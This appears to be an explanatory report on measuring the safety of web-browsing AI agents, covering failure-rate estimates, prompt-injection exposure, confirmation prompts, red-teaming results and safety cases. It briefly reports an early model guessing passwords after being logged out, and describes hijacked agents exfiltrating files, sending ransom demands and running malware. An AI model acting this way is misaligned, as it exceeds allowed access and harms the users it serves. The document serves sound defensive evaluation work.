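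Monitoring can begin before a public release, while employees use the agent. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessing passwords after it had accidentally been logged out of a service. But employees used Sonnet 5 so little outside tests that Anthropic learned less than usual from monitoring it. A small internal trial can reveal surprising behaviour, but it is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

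### Choosing the sites

A developer can't use an overall tail estimate to decide which sites to block. If an agent has no catastrophic failures in 3,000 runs, each on a different site, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the developer divides those sites equally into 20 categories, each category has only 150 runs and a limit of about 2%. A developer who wants to allow shops but not payroll portals therefore needs far more testing than one who wants a single figure for the whole web. Success rates are easier to estimate for each category, but they mostly show where the agent is useful.

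For prompt injection, the developer also needs to know who can post text on a site. A popular email service is full of text from strangers, while an obscure government portal may have none. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. An adversarial test can show whether the agent is safe enough to have both abilities on sites where strangers can post.

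Results from one kind of software may not apply to another. When Claude Mythos 5 was tested without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tests, 0.82% in desktop tests and 29.7% in browser tests. The attackers and scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Saban found the opposite pattern, with hand-written attacks on coding agents succeeding up to 100% of the time against the models that resisted all 140 browser attacks.

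After release, monitoring shows which sites people use the agent on. It provides no evidence about blocked sites, so a developer who wants to unblock one has to test the agent there separately.

### Choosing when the agent must ask

Asking users to confirm an action takes their time, and a tail estimate for each type of action can show whether that is worthwhile. Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment of $200 once in 1,000 payments, and users catch 90% of these errors when it asks them to confirm. Asking then saves 18 cents per payment. If checking takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs about eight cents. Asking is worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be if the agent made the error once in 10,000 payments. An average success rate can't be used for this calculation because it combines payments with harmless lookups. A leaked medical record has no clear dollar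 value, so the developer has to decide without one.

Adversarial tests can show which attacks would still work if the agent had to ask its user before acting. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where it only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% of those where it had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. Asking before every payment wouldn't stop an agent from giving its user a false phone number for their bank, because giving an answer doesn't require approval.

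Monitoring records how often users approve the agent's requests, but a 99.9% approval rate could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that users approve everything without reading it. The developer could find out which by planting wrong requests in a trial with volunteers.

### Withdrawing it

Live monitoring matters most here, but the developer needs a tail estimate to interpret it. Suppose testing predicted three severe losses per million tasks, and users report ten in a million. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because independent failures at the predicted rate would produce ten or more in only about one of every 900 batches of a million tasks. If all ten happened on one site, blocking that site may be enough. If they happened on ten different sites, the original estimate was probably wrong, and the developer should withdraw the agent or at least its permission to pay.

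The success rate is a poor way to detect rare, severe failures, because ten emptied accounts in a million tasks would lower it by only 0.001 percentage points. An adversarial test can justify withdrawing the agent before anyone is harmed. If a researcher shows that one page reliably makes the agent send out private files, it would be a mistake to wait for victims, especially since monitoring often misses leaks.

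### How many harmful events to expect

A developer can combine exposure and vulnerability in one formula:

Expected events = page views × share of pages that are hostile × chance that the agent complies

For a billion page views, the hostile share could come from Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, in which about 0.8 pages per 100,000 contained an injection. The compliance rate could be the 3.70% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in its browser test without safeguards. The result is

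1,000,000,000 × 0.000008 × 0.037 ≈ 300 events

Counting the crawl's injections instead of its pages raises the share to about 1.0 per 100,000 and the result to about 370. One page can contain several injections, so 300 is the better starting point. The table shows the results when one or more of the inputs change.

| Assumption | Views of hostile pages | Compliance rate | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
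| Starting point | 8,000 | 3.70% | 300 |
| Count injections instead of pages | 10,000 | 3.70% | 370 |
| Count only pages with destructive commands or attempted data theft | 125 | 3.70% | 5 |
| Attackers reach one view in 10,000 (hypothetical) | 100,000 | 3.70% | 3,700 |
| Opus 4.8, same browser test | 8,000 | 31.5% | 2,500 |
| Opus 4.8, public contest | 8,000 | 0.19% | 15 |
| Ten billion views | 80,000 | 3.70% | 3,000 |

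Page views add little uncertainty because the developer can count them. The compliance rate is much less certain, since two tests of Opus 4.8 gave rates that differ by a factor of about 170. The lower rate, 0.19%, comes from a contest in which Gray Swan paid people for successful attacks on 11 scenarios involving software tools, coding and desktops. Sonnet 5 had the same rate in that contest, although its rate in the browser test was about 34 times lower than that of Opus 4.8. A developer can narrow this range by testing its own agent in a browser against a stated type of attacker.

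The hostile share is harder to estimate. It changes by a factor of about 60 depending on which injections count as hostile, and nobody has published the share among pages that agents visit. It could also rise quickly if attackers push their pages up the search results. This uncertainty is probably the most important one, because more testing of the agent won't reduce it.

The figure of 300 is an illustration, not a forecast, because its inputs describe three different populations. The billion views would include many private emails and documents. The crawl covered public pages, where the injections were mostly weak. The 3.70% comes from attacks by professionals, which the agent always saw.

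A forecast would need a separate share sⱼ and compliance rate cⱼ for each type of hostile page:

Expected events = N × Σ sⱼcⱼ

An average compliance rate is useful only if the test has the same mix of attacks as the web, and nobody knows that mix. Suppose an agent obeys weak injections 0.1% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time, and 8,000 of its page views are hostile. If 7,900 of those views involve weak injections and 100 involve strong ones, about 48 attacks will succeed. If 100 involve weak injections and 7,900 involve strong ones, about 3,160 will.

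An "event" in this calculation also means only that the agent followed instructions on a page, which may have been as harmless as a request for random numbers. The formula leaves out the agent's own mistakes. If a task takes 20 page views, a billion views amount to 50 million tasks, and one severe mistake per 100,000 tasks would add 500 events, more than the starting estimate for injections.

### Probabilities or adversarial search?

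People who favour probabilities can point out that any useful tool causes some harm. Suppose people paying bills by hand send money to the wrong account once in 5,000 payments and an agent does so once in 20,000. Using the agent would prevent three quarters of these errors. A search for failures would find errors by both people and the agent, but it wouldn't show that the agent makes fewer. Probabilities also let a company budget for refunds and decide which failure to fix first.

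The reply is that an attacker doesn't draw pages at random. *BrowseSafe++* provides strong evidence for this objection. When the researchers used the original injections once, without adapting them, Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5:

| Model | Original injections | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

A developer who relied on the first column would have chosen the wrong model. A search also produces specific failures that engineers can reproduce and fix, whereas an estimated failure rate of one in 20,000 doesn't show them what to change.

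Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, goes further and argues that the most capable AI systems lack the long records, well-defined failures and stable conditions that would make a numerical safety target meaningful. Their possible inputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish comprehensive safety. Navaie therefore uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only as an analogy, and takes from aviation the principle that more severe and less reversible failures require stronger evidence.

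One good argument for estimating probabilities is that a determined search finds something wrong with nearly every agent, so finding a failure doesn't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Participants in Gray Swan's earlier competition broke all 13 models, and comparing those models required a rate per attempt or per scenario, which is a kind of probability. Fixing the failures that a search finds also may not improve an agent much, because users might almost never encounter them.

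Navaie's argument is strongest for harms with no practical ceiling. A shopping agent with a spending cap has well-defined losses, and a developer can sample the shops it will use. Probabilities are the better guide to mistakes and to misleading designs that predate web agents. For prompt injection, an adversarial search is more informative if the developer reports how much effort each success took. The developer can then calculate the expected harm under several assumptions about how often agents meet attackers.

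### What official evaluators recommend

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, first published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It gives practical advice on testing for "agent hijacking", CAISI's term for a successful prompt injection through data the agent reads. It describes tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools.

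CAISI recommends adapting attacks to each new model. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on some of the office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks, which the testers hadn't designed them for.

CAISI also recommends reporting results task by task. It tested five malicious tasks, with an average success rate of 57%. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In the most elaborate, it emailed the user's five largest files to an attacker, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. The average doesn't show that the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program in a high share of attempts, which is alarming because such a program can enable many other attacks.

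CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. Some attacks must therefore have been much less likely to succeed than others, which is another reason to report tasks separately.

In a later post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that more capable models in Gray Swan's competition weren't consistently more secure. A buyer therefore can't infer an agent's resistance to hijacking from its score on ordinary tasks.

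Neither post sets an acceptable failure rate. In January, CAISI was still asking for public advice on securing agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) pointed readers to NIST's general guidance on AI risk and NIST's classification of attacks. By May, NIST and CAISI had started to draft sets of security controls tailored to agents, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

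Researchers have also proposed safety cases, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that deploying a system won't create an unacceptable risk. The developer states an overall claim and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that methods from aviation and nuclear power don't transfer easily to AI because they assume a stable design with clear boundaries and known failures. An AI system's behaviour can change with its prompt, its training or the software around it. The paper offers a reusable template that accepts several kinds of evidence, including tests, expert judgement and records from actual use.

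For a web agent, the overall claim might be that severe losses will stay below one per 100,000 tasks on approved sites. A developer could support it with four smaller claims:

- **Payments above $200 are impossible.** An engineer can check the code that blocks them.
- **Mistakes on ordinary sites are rare enough.** This needs a random sample of the approved sites and an upper limit.
- **Attackers with a stated budget rarely succeed.** This needs an adaptive test with the product's safeguards switched on.
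- **The developer would notice a new problem quickly.** This needs evidence from monitoring, including an estimate of how many losses go unreported.

Dividing the argument this way makes it harder to use strong evidence for one claim to make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a million payments made without incident wouldn't support the claim about attackers.

The developer usually supplies both the argument and the evidence, so outside checks matter. In a pilot review of ten papers on AI safety and alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main result. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks has an upper limit of about 28%, so they are probably uncommon.

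### A minimum report

Readers can't use a failure rate to make any of these decisions unless they know how the tester obtained it. The following is a proposed minimum for what to report about that, with an invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Sites among the million most popular domains where a visitor can pay or change an account, sampled at random |
| Number of sites | 3,000 |
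| Runs per site | One |
| Severity counts | No catastrophic actions, 12 minor harms, 2,988 runs without harm |
| Upper limits | 0.1% for catastrophic actions (one-sided, 95% confidence), or 0.2% if the judge misses half of them |
| Attacker's budget | 64 adaptive attempts in each of 129 further scenarios, with successes reported per attempt and per scenario |
| Safeguards in force | Named versions of the injection filter and confirmation rules, with results for each switched on and off |

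The severity counts should also cover the adversarial test, because a single success rate combines malicious goals that differ in severity. In *ANGLER*, about a third of these goals only require the agent to visit a particular page, while 17% involve completing a transaction.

The report should state how the tester calculated the upper limit. Saban gives 2.60% for no successes in 140 attempts, using a two-sided interval. The one-sided formula gives 2.1% for the same result. Either method is defensible, but a reader comparing two agents needs to know that the tester used the same one for both.

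"Safeguards on" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify which safeguards the agent had. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time without safeguards, 10.8% with the old ones and 1.9% with the improved ones.

When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in early 2026, only one developer had published success rates by number of attempts, or with safeguards both on and off.

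Publishing the attacks themselves is harder. Saban objects that nobody can reproduce a success rate if researchers describe their technique but withhold the optimised text. But publishing it would help real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and some attacks on open-weight models, offered evaluations on the full benchmark on request, and shared the complete competition data with the US and UK government institutes. Web agent developers could do the same, so that independent evaluators can check a result without the attacks becoming public.
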